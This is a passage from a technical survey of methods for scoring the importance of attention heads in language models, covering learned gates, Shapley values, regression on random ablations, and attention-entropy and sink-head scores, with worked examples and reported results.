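For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10 scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and about 0.86 for irrelevance.

In the four-head example, C stays open under both pressures and is facilitating, while D stays closed and is interfering. Both duplicates are open under pressure toward 1, but only one is open under pressure toward 0, so the method labels that one facilitating and the other irrelevant. "Irrelevant" here means unnecessary given the heads that stayed open, and another run could swap the two labels.

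Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on grammar, common-sense and mathematics questions, with ten random seeds for each combination. Fitting the gates takes minutes for models of this size. Most heads were irrelevant for grammar (63.0%) and common sense (64.6%), and about a quarter were facilitating (25.6% and 27.4%). For mathematics, 52.6% were facilitating and 39.0% irrelevant. Nam and colleagues think mathematics differs because solving a problem in several steps is more complex.

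To check the labels, they set the gates to their G⁺ values and closed heads in order of score. Closing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, closing irrelevant ones barely changed it, and closing interfering ones raised it. This confirms the labels in the gated model, but it is weaker evidence about the intact model, where the interfering heads are all active and may change what the others contribute.

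They also compared the scores with activation patching on one of the models. Heads identified by patching tended to have high facilitation scores. But for this comparison they used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, because a head could be facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in another.

A variant of the method identifies heads that matter for one version of a task but not another. Nam and colleagues used six simple word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, and presented each through either ten examples or a written instruction. They used five of the tasks to fit a single set of gates to preserve performance on one format and destroy it on the other, then tested the gates on the sixth. When the test task was plurals, gates fitted to preserve the example format reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates fitted to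 preserve the instruction format separated the two less well, reducing accuracy to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions. Some heads therefore seem to matter more for one format than the other, although how well the formats can be separated depends on the task.

### Straight-through gates

A straight-through estimator is a simpler way to train a gate. In the forward pass, the gate is 1 if a trainable number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the backward pass, the program computes the gradient as if the gate were a smooth function of that number. Louizos and colleagues decided against this method because its gradients are biased, but it is easy to implement and keeps every gate at exactly 0 or 1.

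When all the gates are open, the task gradient for each one is the same first-order score as before, multiplied by the slope of the smooth function, but training recomputes it as other gates close. In the four-head example, heads A and B both start with a task gradient of 0, so the penalty pushes both gates down. If they start at the same value and there is no noise, they close at the same time. The task gradient for each is then 4, which pushes both back up, and they can keep opening and closing together. Real heads are never exact duplicates, so small differences or noise would usually stop their gates from moving together.

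Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, used straight-through gates to find heads that a language model can do without. They wanted to know whether removing these heads would stop the model from reciting passages of its training data. They froze the weights of GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models and minimized

max(0, loss with gates − original loss) + λ × Σ sigmoid(α),

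where α is the trainable number behind each gate. The first term is zero as long as the gated model predicts text at least as well as the original. All gates started open, with α = 5, and trained for 1,000 steps on batches of eight text sequences. The final set was not the one from the last step, but the one with the lowest loss relative to the original model on any training batch.

They trained the gates on either WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. With WikiText, the results were:

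| Model | Heads kept | Original perplexity | Perplexity with selected heads | Perplexity with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 471 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

The random sets had the same number of heads as the selected ones, so the choice of heads matters. The number of passages that GPT-2-XL recited after a 16-token prompt also fell, from 5,590 to 315.

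All three models predicted WikiText better after losing more than a third of their heads, although their weights had not changed. The gates were trained on other text from the same collection, so choosing heads probably acted as mild training that adapted the models to Wikipedia articles. Haider and colleagues raise this possibility, which means the kept heads may not be the ones the original model relied on. The gates trained on LAMBADA kept a different and larger set, with 642 heads in GPT-2-XL.

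Chance could also have affected the result, since eight sequences are a small sample and the batch with the best result out of 1,000 may have been lucky. "Redundant" here means that the model did well on some batch without these heads as a group. Any one of them could still be important if the others were present.

### Searching for heads to remove

The penalty can also apply to closed gates instead of open ones, so that training searches for the smallest set of heads whose removal changes a behavior. Two studies from 2026 do this for contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor text that appeared earlier in its prompt, even when that text is unhelpful. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains noisy straight-through gates until the model favors the answer it would have given without the distracting text, while a loss term penalizes closed gates.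 *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses a similar search, then ranks the heads by their trained gate values and removes the top 80. That number was chosen on separate data to balance resistance to distraction against harm on ordinary prompts.

Penalizing closed gates makes the search select both of two duplicate heads, whereas a search for heads to keep needs only one. Suppose the aim in the four-head example is to make f as low as possible, with a penalty of 1 for each closed head. Closing A alone doesn't lower f, because B duplicates it, but closing A, B and C lowers f to −1, for a total of 2 including the penalty. No other choice gives a lower total. As the penalty varies, A and B stay closed up to a penalty of 2 each, and C up to 3. D would close only if the penalty were below −1, meaning a reward of more than 1 for each closed gate. These thresholds match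 the integrated gradients scores.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* ranks heads by their gate values after one run, which takes much less compute than a sweep. But these values also depend on the starting point, the learning rate and when training stopped, so a head with a gate value of 3 is not necessarily more important than one with a value of 2.

### Whether different runs select the same heads

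The ten seeds that Nam and colleagues used for each model and task show how much the selected heads can vary. The table gives the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, as a range over the four models:

| Task | In every run | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

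For grammar, almost no head was labeled facilitating in every run, but more than two thirds were in at least one. The runs still overlapped more than they would have by chance. If each run had labeled a random quarter of the heads as facilitating, about 94% of heads would have received the label at least once and practically none every time. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. They recommend fitting the gates more than once.

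*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) trained two straight-through masks independently in each of three models, and each mask selected 32 heads. The two masks shared 18 heads in Qwen3-4B, 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 18 in Gemma-3-12B. In Llama, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of 32 would share one head on average. The masks, labeled "gate-on" and "gate-off", served different purposes, so some of the disagreement may come from that difference rather than from chance in training.

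In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different sets of connections in GPT-2 that could each perform the IOI task. They gated the connections between components, and after finding one set that worked, they trained again with an extra penalty for reusing any of its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either set. Both got every test example right. They argue that a task can have several separate mechanisms that all operate in the normal model and are not just backups that take over after damage.

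However, their test replaced everything outside the selected set with zeros, so it shows that each set is enough to perform the task, but not that the intact model uses both. Two sets with few connections in common can also involve many of the same heads, so the overlap in heads may be much larger than 4.1%.

One can use the variation between runs by training the gates many times and recording how often each head survives. In the four-head example with a penalty of 1, C would survive every time, D never, and A and B about half the time each. A survival rate near one half can therefore be a sign that a head has a substitute, which cannot be seen from a single run.

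## Shapley values and other scores from random subsets of heads

Heads A and B in the four-head example do the same job. Single-head ablation gives each of them 0, and a learned gate may give one of them the full 4 points. The Shapley value splits the points equally. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for the players in a cooperative game to share what they earn together. In a transformer, the players are the heads, and the payoff of a set S of heads is

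v(S) = metric with only the heads in S active − metric with no heads active.

### The formula

Suppose the heads join the model one at a time, in random order, until all of them are active. A head's marginal contribution is the change in the payoff when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all n! possible orders. Many orders place the same set S before head h, and grouping them gives

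φ_h = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {h}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain h. The weights treat all set sizes equally. With 144 heads, all the sets of 10 other heads together count as much as all the sets of 130.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used this formula to score the filters of image classifiers. It is the only way to divide the full payoff among the components that has three properties:

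- A component that never changes the payoff, whichever others are present, scores 0.
- Two components that are interchangeable in every set get the same score.
- If a metric is the sum of two other metrics, each component's score is the sum of its scores on those two.

### The four-head example

In the four-head example, A adds 4 points if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after. The table shows each head's average contribution by the number of heads already active:

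| Heads already active | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The Shapley values sum to 6, the performance of the full model. Single-head ablation uses only the row with three heads already active, so it scores each duplicate while the other is active.

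Integrated gradients produced the same four scores. The two methods always agree if the metric is linear in each gate. With every gate at t, the derivative for one head then equals its average contribution when each of the other heads is present with probability t. For head A this is 4(1 − t), or 4 points times the chance that B is absent. A particular set of s other heads has a probability of t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s), and averaging this over t gives

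∫₀¹ t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) dt = s! (n − 1 − s)! / n!,

which is the weight in the Shapley formula.

Real models are not linear in their gates. Suppose a model has two heads with gates x and y, and its performance is x²y. The Shapley value uses only open and closed gates, so it gives each head 1/2. Integrated gradients also uses the values in between, and gives 2/3 to the first head and 1/3 to the second.

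### Sampling instead of exact calculation

An exact calculation needs the payoff of every possible set, which is easy with few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats a single head's query, key and value inputs as three players, each taking its value from either the original prompt or a contrasting one, so there are only eight combinations to evaluate. With 144 heads there are far too many sets, so researchers estimate the average from random orders. One order takes about as many evaluations as ablating each head in the model separately, and it provides only one noisy sample per head.

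*Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) reduces the computation needed with two shortcuts adapted from Ghorbani and Zou. It removes heads from the full model in random order and stops when fewer than half remain. Ghorbani and Zou stopped when performance fell below a threshold. Held and Yang preferred a fixed fraction because it needs no tuning for each dataset and gives more weight to a head's effect when most of the model is present.

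They also stop sampling a head once they are confident that it is not harmful. After t samples with standard deviation σ, the margin of error around the average is

σ √(2 log(3/δ) / t) + 3R log(3/δ) / t,

with δ = 0.1 and R = 1, the range of the accuracy. If the average minus this margin is above zero, sampling stops for that head. Suppose a head's contributions have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If it adds 5 points on average, about 220 samples are enough, but if it adds 1 point, about 1,200 are necessary. Most of the computation therefore goes to heads that are harmful or close to neutral, and the scores of the most useful heads are the least precise.

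### Pruning a multilingual model

Held and Yang wanted to know whether heads that specialize in some languages interfere with others. They trained XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples of two tasks. They computed the heads' Shapley values for each language on 512 examples, deleted the heads with negative values, and left the weights unchanged. For comparison, they deleted the same number of heads at random or according to the gradient score of Michel and colleagues.

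The first task was XNLI, a version of the MNLI task in 15 languages. Depending on the language, the method deleted 4 to 9 heads:

| Accuracy on XNLI | Average of 15 languages | English | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 73.6 | 84.1 | 73.5 | 63.4 |
| Random | 70.1 | 81.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 |
| Gradient score | 74.1 | 84.3 | 77.2 | 63.1 |
| Shapley value | 75.2 | 85.1 | 77.2 | 63.8 |

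Pruning by Shapley value raised accuracy significantly in 12 of the 15 languages. Pruning by the gradient score did so in three and lowered it significantly in one.

The second task was labeling parts of speech in 13 languages. Seven languages had no heads with negative values, so there was nothing to delete and accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy rose in the other six, most in Chinese, where deleting 18 heads raised it from 50.2% to 62.6%. Deleting 18 random heads instead raised it to 55.3%, so part of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads.

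These results do not show that averaging over subsets was necessary. The gradient score ignores the sign, so it keeps harmful heads. Held and Yang did not test single-head ablation, which would also find a head like D. Their method took several days on one GPU, about 100 times as much computation as the gradient score.

They also used the XNLI scores to remove heads one after another. Averaged over all sizes of the pruned model, accuracy was 5.8 points higher than with random removal and 0.6 points higher than with the gradient score. The largest lead over the gradient score was 12.2 points, when the model was at 44% of its original capacity. The gradient score did better once more than 80% of the heads had been removed, but by then neither method was much better than guessing.

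### Agreement across languages

On XNLI, the Shapley values ranked the heads similarly in all the languages except Swahili. The clearest difference was the fifth head in layer 6, which had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. Of the languages tested, Swahili had the fewest examples in XLM-R's original training data. Held and Yang could not tell whether the smaller amount of training data or the language itself explains the difference.

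Because the rankings were so similar, pruning every language with the English values worked about as well as using each language's own. Swahili was again an exception, with accuracy falling from 63.4% to 63.3%. For parts of speech, all the English values were positive, so they did not identify the heads that were harmful in other languages.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

An approach that needs less compute is to remove random sets of heads, record the metric each time, and fit a linear model that predicts the metric from the heads that remain. Each head's coefficient is its score. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) developed this method for components of any kind and tested it on filters and rows of weight matrices in three image classifiers, removing 5% or 10% of the components at a time. The fitted scores predicted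 the effects of new removals better than single-component ablation, a first-order gradient estimate, or two methods that use integrated gradients. However, each fit used 50,000 to 200,000 removals.

The meaning of a coefficient depends on how many heads each run removes. Suppose a researcher removes each of the four heads independently with probability q. Head A matters only when B is missing, so with enough data its coefficient is 4q:

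| Chance of removing each head | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3 | −1 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | −1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

As q approaches 0, the scores approach the single-head ablation effects. Averaging the scores over all values of q from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values. At q = 0.5, every set of heads is equally likely, and the scores are Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory. They match the Shapley values in this example but can differ in other cases. If a task is worth 1 point and the model needs all three of a set of heads to do it, each head has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

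### Finding the few heads that matter for a task

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove only about 1% to 5% of the heads in each run, so their scores should be close to single-head effects. They fit the linear model with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero by penalizing the sum of their absolute values. If only k of N heads matter and their effects roughly add up, in theory the number of runs should need to grow only in proportion to k log(N/k). For 5 heads out of 1,024, that is about 27 times an unknown constant.

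They compared the method with single-head ablation and with a greedy search, which removes the head whose removal does the most damage, retests the remaining heads, and repeats until it has removed five. The table shows how many percentage points performance fell when they removed the top five heads from Llama 3.1 8B. For swearing, it shows the percentage fall in the number of swear words.

| Task | Greedy search (5,120 runs) | Single-head ablation (1,024 runs) | Lasso (100 or 200 runs) |
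|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The run counts don't include the runs needed for tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three removal rates, then keeping the setting for which removing its top heads does the most damage. If each setting uses new random sets, this takes 1,800 runs, more than single-head ablation needs.

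Across six Llama and Qwen models, removing five heads lowered GSM8K scores by 23 to 61 points and MBPP scores by 7 to 49 points. The average score on four general benchmarks never fell by more than 3.7 points. But the damage is this specific partly because Bair and colleagues first exclude "universal" heads that affect many tasks. Removing one of these from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the average mathematics score by 81 points and the general score by 38.

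The Lasso ranking is reliable only for the strongest heads. For GSM8K, each of the 100 runs removed 2% of the heads, so a typical head was missing from only about two runs. On average, the Lasso top five shared only a third of its heads with the top five from single-head ablation, rising to about half with 300 runs. Two heads alone account for a drop of 35 points, and the heads in the other three places matter much less. An earlier study of arithmetic had found that the two strongest heads attend to the two numbers in a sum.

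Removing the top five heads lowered scores on a separate arithmetic test by 55.4 points when their outputs were replaced with averages and by 60.2 points when they were replaced with zeros. The two methods also had similar effects on GSM8K. This check seems to have changed only the method of removing the chosen heads, so it does not show that scoring heads with averages would select the same five.

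### A ranking of 1,152 heads from 200 runs

*See What I See, Know What I Think* applies the same method to Qwen3-4B. One copy of the model reads a question and passes its stored keys and values to a second copy, which answers it. The researchers ran this 200 times, each time removing about 5% of the first copy's 1,152 query heads, and fitted a Lasso model to the resulting accuracies. They added up the scores of the four query heads in each key-value group, kept the highest-scoring groups, and set the stored keys and values of the rest to zero.

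When the second copy could also see the question, keeping the 10 top-ranked of the 288 groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, and keeping 10 random groups gave 88.4%. With 50 groups, accuracy was 87.6% for the top-ranked groups and 60.5% for random ones. Since 50 random groups did much worse than 10, the ranking may have helped mainly by excluding groups that lower accuracy when others are missing.

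The researchers call the ranking a heuristic. There were far fewer runs than heads, and many coefficients were at or near zero, so the order of the lower groups depends partly on how the program breaks ties. The test also differs from the scoring, which removed the outputs of query heads and left the keys and values intact.

### Interactions that a linear model misses

A linear model can predict performance well and still fail to capture important redundancy. In the four-head example, a linear model fit to random sets with half the heads removed explains 82% of the variance. But it predicts a 2-point drop in performance from removing A alone, which actually has no effect.

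Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similarly good fit in real models. They ablated heads in ten models that name the main object in a picture, replacing the keys and values of the image with averages. In one model, in 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect. Their linear model, fitted to removals of many heads at once, explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model. They could recover 80% of the full effect by restoring fewer heads when they ranked heads with the linear model than when they used single-head ablation or attention weights. They had to remove many more heads to reduce the effect below 20%, which they interpret as a sign of redundancy.

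*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) models the interactions directly. It fits decision trees to the results of random removals and extracts the combinations of heads that matter most. For A and B, the fitted model can include a term of −4 that applies when both are present, which corrects the error above. Butler and colleagues tested the method on history questions with Llama 3.1 8B, taking three layers (96 heads) at a time. Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with Lasso or by taking the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the later layers.

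Bair and colleagues got about the same drop on GSM8K with 300 runs over the whole model as ProxySPEX did with 500 runs over 96 heads. But the original ProxySPEX study used ten times as many runs, so this comparison does not test ProxySPEX at its best.

### A pairwise approximation for TinyLlama

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, uses only single heads and pairs within a layer. The payoff is not the model's performance. For each of 500 mathematics problems, Bouchaffra records which token gets the most attention at each position, and measures how much this record varies between problems. This is the entropy H of the record. The score is

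φ_i = H_i + ½ Σ_j I(i; j),

where I(i; j) is the mutual information, or how much the records of heads i and j have in common. In TinyLlama, which has 22 layers of 32 heads, the highest scores were in layers 8 to 16.

The second term has the wrong sign for a Shapley value. Suppose two heads always have the same record, with an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is also 1 bit, so each should have a Shapley value of 0.5. The formula gives each of them 1.5 and ranks them above an independent head with the same entropy, which gets 1. Redundancy raises a head's score instead of lowering it. The paper's general formula would give the pair term a minus sign.

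The entropy estimates are also doubtful. In BERT's first layer, the mutual information was about 6.215 for nearly every pair of heads. Bouchaffra interprets this as redundancy, but 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 examples allow. The estimate would reach that value if each head had a different record for every example, even if the heads had little in common.

Bouchaffra tested the GPT-2 scores by pruning heads but did not test the TinyLlama ranking this way. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal was sometimes better.

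### Whether damaged models should count

Half of the weight in a Shapley value comes from sets with fewer than half of the other heads. The model was never trained to work with so many heads missing, and Ghorbani and Zou note that performance in very small subnetworks falls to almost nothing. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes a related objection to Shapley values for a model's inputs, that the scores can depend on how the model responds to combinations that never occur in real data. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of inputs should not count.

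Stopping early, as Held and Yang do, leaves out the most damaged models but also changes the score. If only removals that leave at least two heads count, A and B get 2/3 each instead of 2, while C and D keep their scores. The total is then about 3.3 instead of 6, so the result is no longer a Shapley value. The changed score may be better for pruning. When Held and Yang removed heads in order of score, their version beat ordinary sampling by 1.6 points on average. But they changed both the stopping point and the sampling rule, so the gain may not come from stopping early.

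Shah and colleagues accept that ablation puts a model in an unusual state, and they aim to predict how it behaves in that state. One can then test whether the scores predict the effects of removals that weren't used to fit them. A good fit shows that the ablated models behave predictably, but not that they work like the intact model.

### What a fair share measures

Kumar and colleagues also object that a Shapley value averages the effects of many different interventions and need not match any one of them. Head A has a value of 2, but removing it lowers performance by either 0 or 4 points. If C were worth only 1.5 points, A would rank above it, even though an engineer could delete A without lowering performance and could not do the same with C. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) similarly proves that an input to a logical function can appear in no minimal explanation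 of the output and still score higher than an input that does appear in one.

The scores also depend on what counts as a player. If the model had a third copy of A, each copy would get 4/3. If a researcher instead scored A and B as one unit, which might make sense for heads that share keys and values, the pair would get 4 and rank above C. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant input to a model can also change the scores of other inputs.

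Equal sharing between duplicates follows from the symmetry property, which few people would dispute. The additivity property is more controversial, and Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Ghorbani and Zou defend it on practical grounds. If several hospitals cannot share their test data, each can compute the scores on its own patients, and adding up the results gives the correct scores for the combined metric. Similarly, averaging a head's Shapley values over 15 languages gives its exact Shapley value for the average accuracy.

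## Scores read from attention weights and head outputs

The methods so far remove heads or estimate the effect of removing them. Another approach, which takes less compute, is to run the intact model and describe how each head behaves. Some of these scores use only the attention weights, and others also use the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

### Entropy, confidence and output norm

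Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. At position i it is

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij log A_ij,

and the head's score is the average over positions and texts. Confidence is the average of the head's largest attention weight. The output norm is the average length of h_i, the vector the head writes.

Take a position that can attend to four tokens:

| | Peaked pattern | Uniform pattern |
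|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.25 |

Entropy is 0 when a head puts all its attention on one token, and reaches its maximum of log n when the head divides its attention equally among n tokens. This maximum rises from 1.39 for four tokens to 6.9 for a thousand, so entropies are only comparable between texts of similar length.

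Ranking heads by low entropy or high confidence assumes that a head attending mostly to one token has a specific function, while a head with diffuse attention only computes a rough average. Ranking by output norm assumes that a head matters more if it adds a larger vector to the residual stream.

None of the three scores measures a causal effect. Attention weights show where a head reads, but not what it writes or whether later layers use that output. Suppose the four tokens above have the values 0.1, 4, 4 and 4, and the output matrix leaves the weighted average unchanged. The peaked pattern then writes 0.22 and the uniform pattern writes 3.03, about 14 times as much.

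The output norm includes the effect of the values, but not what the rest of the model does with the head's output. In the four-head example, the heads could all attend equally sharply and write equally long vectors, in which case they would tie on all three scores even though their ablation effects are 0, 0, 3 and −1.

### Confidence and relevance in a translation model

Before adding gates to their translation models, Voita and colleagues compared confidence with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the logit of the model's top-ranked token and works backward, dividing that number among the neurons that produced it. If a neuron adds two inputs that contribute 3 and 1, the first receives three quarters of the neuron's relevance and the second one quarter. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

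A head's relevance is the sum of the relevances of the numbers in its output, divided by the total for all heads in its layer and averaged over the generated tokens. Because of the division, the scores rank heads only within a layer. The method needs no gradients, but it ignores nonlinear activation functions. It also measures relevance in the intact model, so a head can score high even if another head could replace it.

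In each encoder layer, a few heads were much more relevant than the rest. Relevance and confidence agreed "to a reasonable extent", but Voita and colleagues do not report a correlation. The agreement was clearest for positional heads, whose largest weight falls on the same neighboring position at least 90% of the time. Every positional head had a confidence above 0.8, and most of them were among the most relevant heads.

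The one clear exception was in the first layer, where the most relevant head had low confidence. This head tracked rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, not counting sentences made up entirely of very common tokens. All four models that Voita and colleagues examined had such a head, and its function remained after they pruned the encoder from 48 heads to 17.

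This head got a low confidence score because confidence measures how much weight the head gives its top token, not how consistently it selects that token. A head that always gives the rarest word a weight of 0.3 and spreads the rest over the other tokens has low confidence, but it still carries information about rare words.

### Heads that attend to the first token

Confidence can also be high for a head that does almost nothing. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is useful. Many heads in language models then put nearly all their attention on the first token, which is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink and call these heads sink heads. A sink head that gives the marker a weight of 0.97 has the same low entropy and high confidence as the peaked pattern above.

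A sink head's output hardly depends on the text. In a model that generates text from left to right, the first position can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same for every text that begins with the start-of-text marker. A head that attends only to this marker therefore adds the same vector at every position, and it adds almost nothing if that vector is short.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave each head a sink score, the attention weight it places on the first token, averaged over the positions in a text. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Removing a head with a high sink score usually made almost no difference. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects, including some clear drops, mostly in Gemma,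 which has only 272 heads.

The sink score is more useful for finding dispensable heads than important ones. Heads in the early layers of Gemma and Qwen had low sink scores, yet removing them also made little difference. The early layers of Llama were an exception in the other direction, because their heads had fairly high sink scores but removing them occasionally reduced accuracy. Sok and colleagues define a sink head as one with both a high sink score and almost no ablation effect, so sink heads are redundant by definition. The testable finding is that heads with high sink scores tend to have small ablation effects.

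They also pruned whole groups of heads, starting with the highest sink scores and sparing the first and last layers. They compared this with two existing pruning methods. Mag-SP ranks components by the size of their weights, and Wanda-SP also takes the model's activations into account. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Share pruned | Intact | Sink score | Wanda-SP | Mag-SP |
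|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 | 64.1 | 59.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 | 64.3 | 61.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6 | 69.4 | 57.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

Sok and colleagues set the pruned heads' output matrices to zero, which removed even the constant part of these heads' outputs, and the models still did almost as well on these tests. The researchers did not measure the length of the output vectors, so the results do not directly show that these heads' outputs are small.

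Other tests were less favorable. With 12.5% pruned, Qwen3-4B's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 86.1% to 31.7%, though it fell further, to 18.8%, with Wanda-SP. With 25% pruned, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.7 to 20.6, but only to 10.8 with Wanda-SP. The better pruning method therefore depends on the metric.

The sink score and Mag-SP selected very different heads. Sok and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. For Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the overlap was between 0.10 and 0.13. Two random sets would overlap by about 0.07 if each contained an eighth of the heads and by about 0.14 if each contained a quarter, so the measured overlaps are close to chance.

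The sink score's overlap with Wanda-SP was 0.22 for Gemma, 0.45 for Llama and 0.43 for Qwen. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.45 share about 62% of their heads. In Llama and Qwen, Wanda-SP overlapped much less with Mag-SP (0.19 and 0.13) than with the sink score.

A head's sink score also depends on the text and the architecture. Scores fell as texts got longer, but least for the heads with the highest scores. In a model whose softmax lets all the weights approach zero, a head with nothing useful to attend to would not need a sink. Sok and colleagues expect their score would then be low for every head and could no longer rank the heads.

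They suggest that heads that attend only to their own position may also be redundant, since these heads bring in no information from other tokens. This is less convincing, because such a head still multiplies the vector at that position by its value and output matrices, so its output can depend on the text and be useful to later layers.

### Entropy as a sign of a wrong answer

Low entropy does not always single out the most informative heads. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used the spread of attention to predict whether a model's answer was right. For each head, they computed

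1 − Σ_j A_ij²

and averaged it over positions. This is 0.06 for the peaked pattern above and 0.75 for the uniform one. It rises with the 2-Rényi entropy, −log Σ_j A_ij², a relative of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to the largest attention weights.

The formula also measures how strongly a small change in the scaled dot products would change the attention weights. Ostmeier and colleagues think that training has not yet settled diffuse patterns, so an answer that relies on them is less likely to have support in the training data. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the spread fell on questions the model was learning to answer, but only by about 0.0035.

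The method averages the spread over all heads and treats a higher average as a sign of a wrong answer. Across five models and five datasets, a correct answer had a lower average than an incorrect one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was only 54%.

They also trained a classifier to predict correctness from the separate values for each head. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the heads with the highest entropy contributed most to the classifier's predictions. The evidence is a single chart of one model on one set of trivia questions.

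Even if the finding holds more widely, it concerns how useful a head's entropy is to the classifier, not how much the language model depends on the head. A head might spread its attention when the model is unsure without influencing the answer. A head that always attends sharply gives the classifier nearly the same value for every question, so it cannot help separate right answers from wrong ones, even if the model depends on it. Ostmeier and colleagues did not remove individual heads from the language models, so they did not test whether the models depended on the high-entropy heads.

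Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models of equal size that had either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The models with wide heads were better at finding information in long texts, but differences in how sharp their attention was did not fully explain the advantage.

### The length and direction of the output

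The simplest way to measure what a head writes is to take the norm of its output. Like zero ablation, this score includes any constant offset. In the earlier example, the head that writes 10 + 1 or 10 − 1 has an average output norm of 10, so it ranks above the head that writes +3 or −3, whose average norm is 3. The average squared norms equal the two heads' zero-ablation scores.

Raw lengths are also hard to compare between layers. Sok and colleagues note that in most current models, later layers' outputs are smaller relative to the residual stream. A vector of the same length may therefore matter less in a late layer than in an early one.

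The norm of a head's output also doesn't depend on the output's direction. Suppose the direction that raises the logit of the right answer is (1, 0). A head that writes (0, 5) has an output norm of 5 but adds nothing to that logit directly. A head that writes (2, 1) has a norm of only 2.24 but directly adds 2. Projecting each output onto the answer's direction gives these heads scores of 0 and 2.

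### Logit-contribution scores

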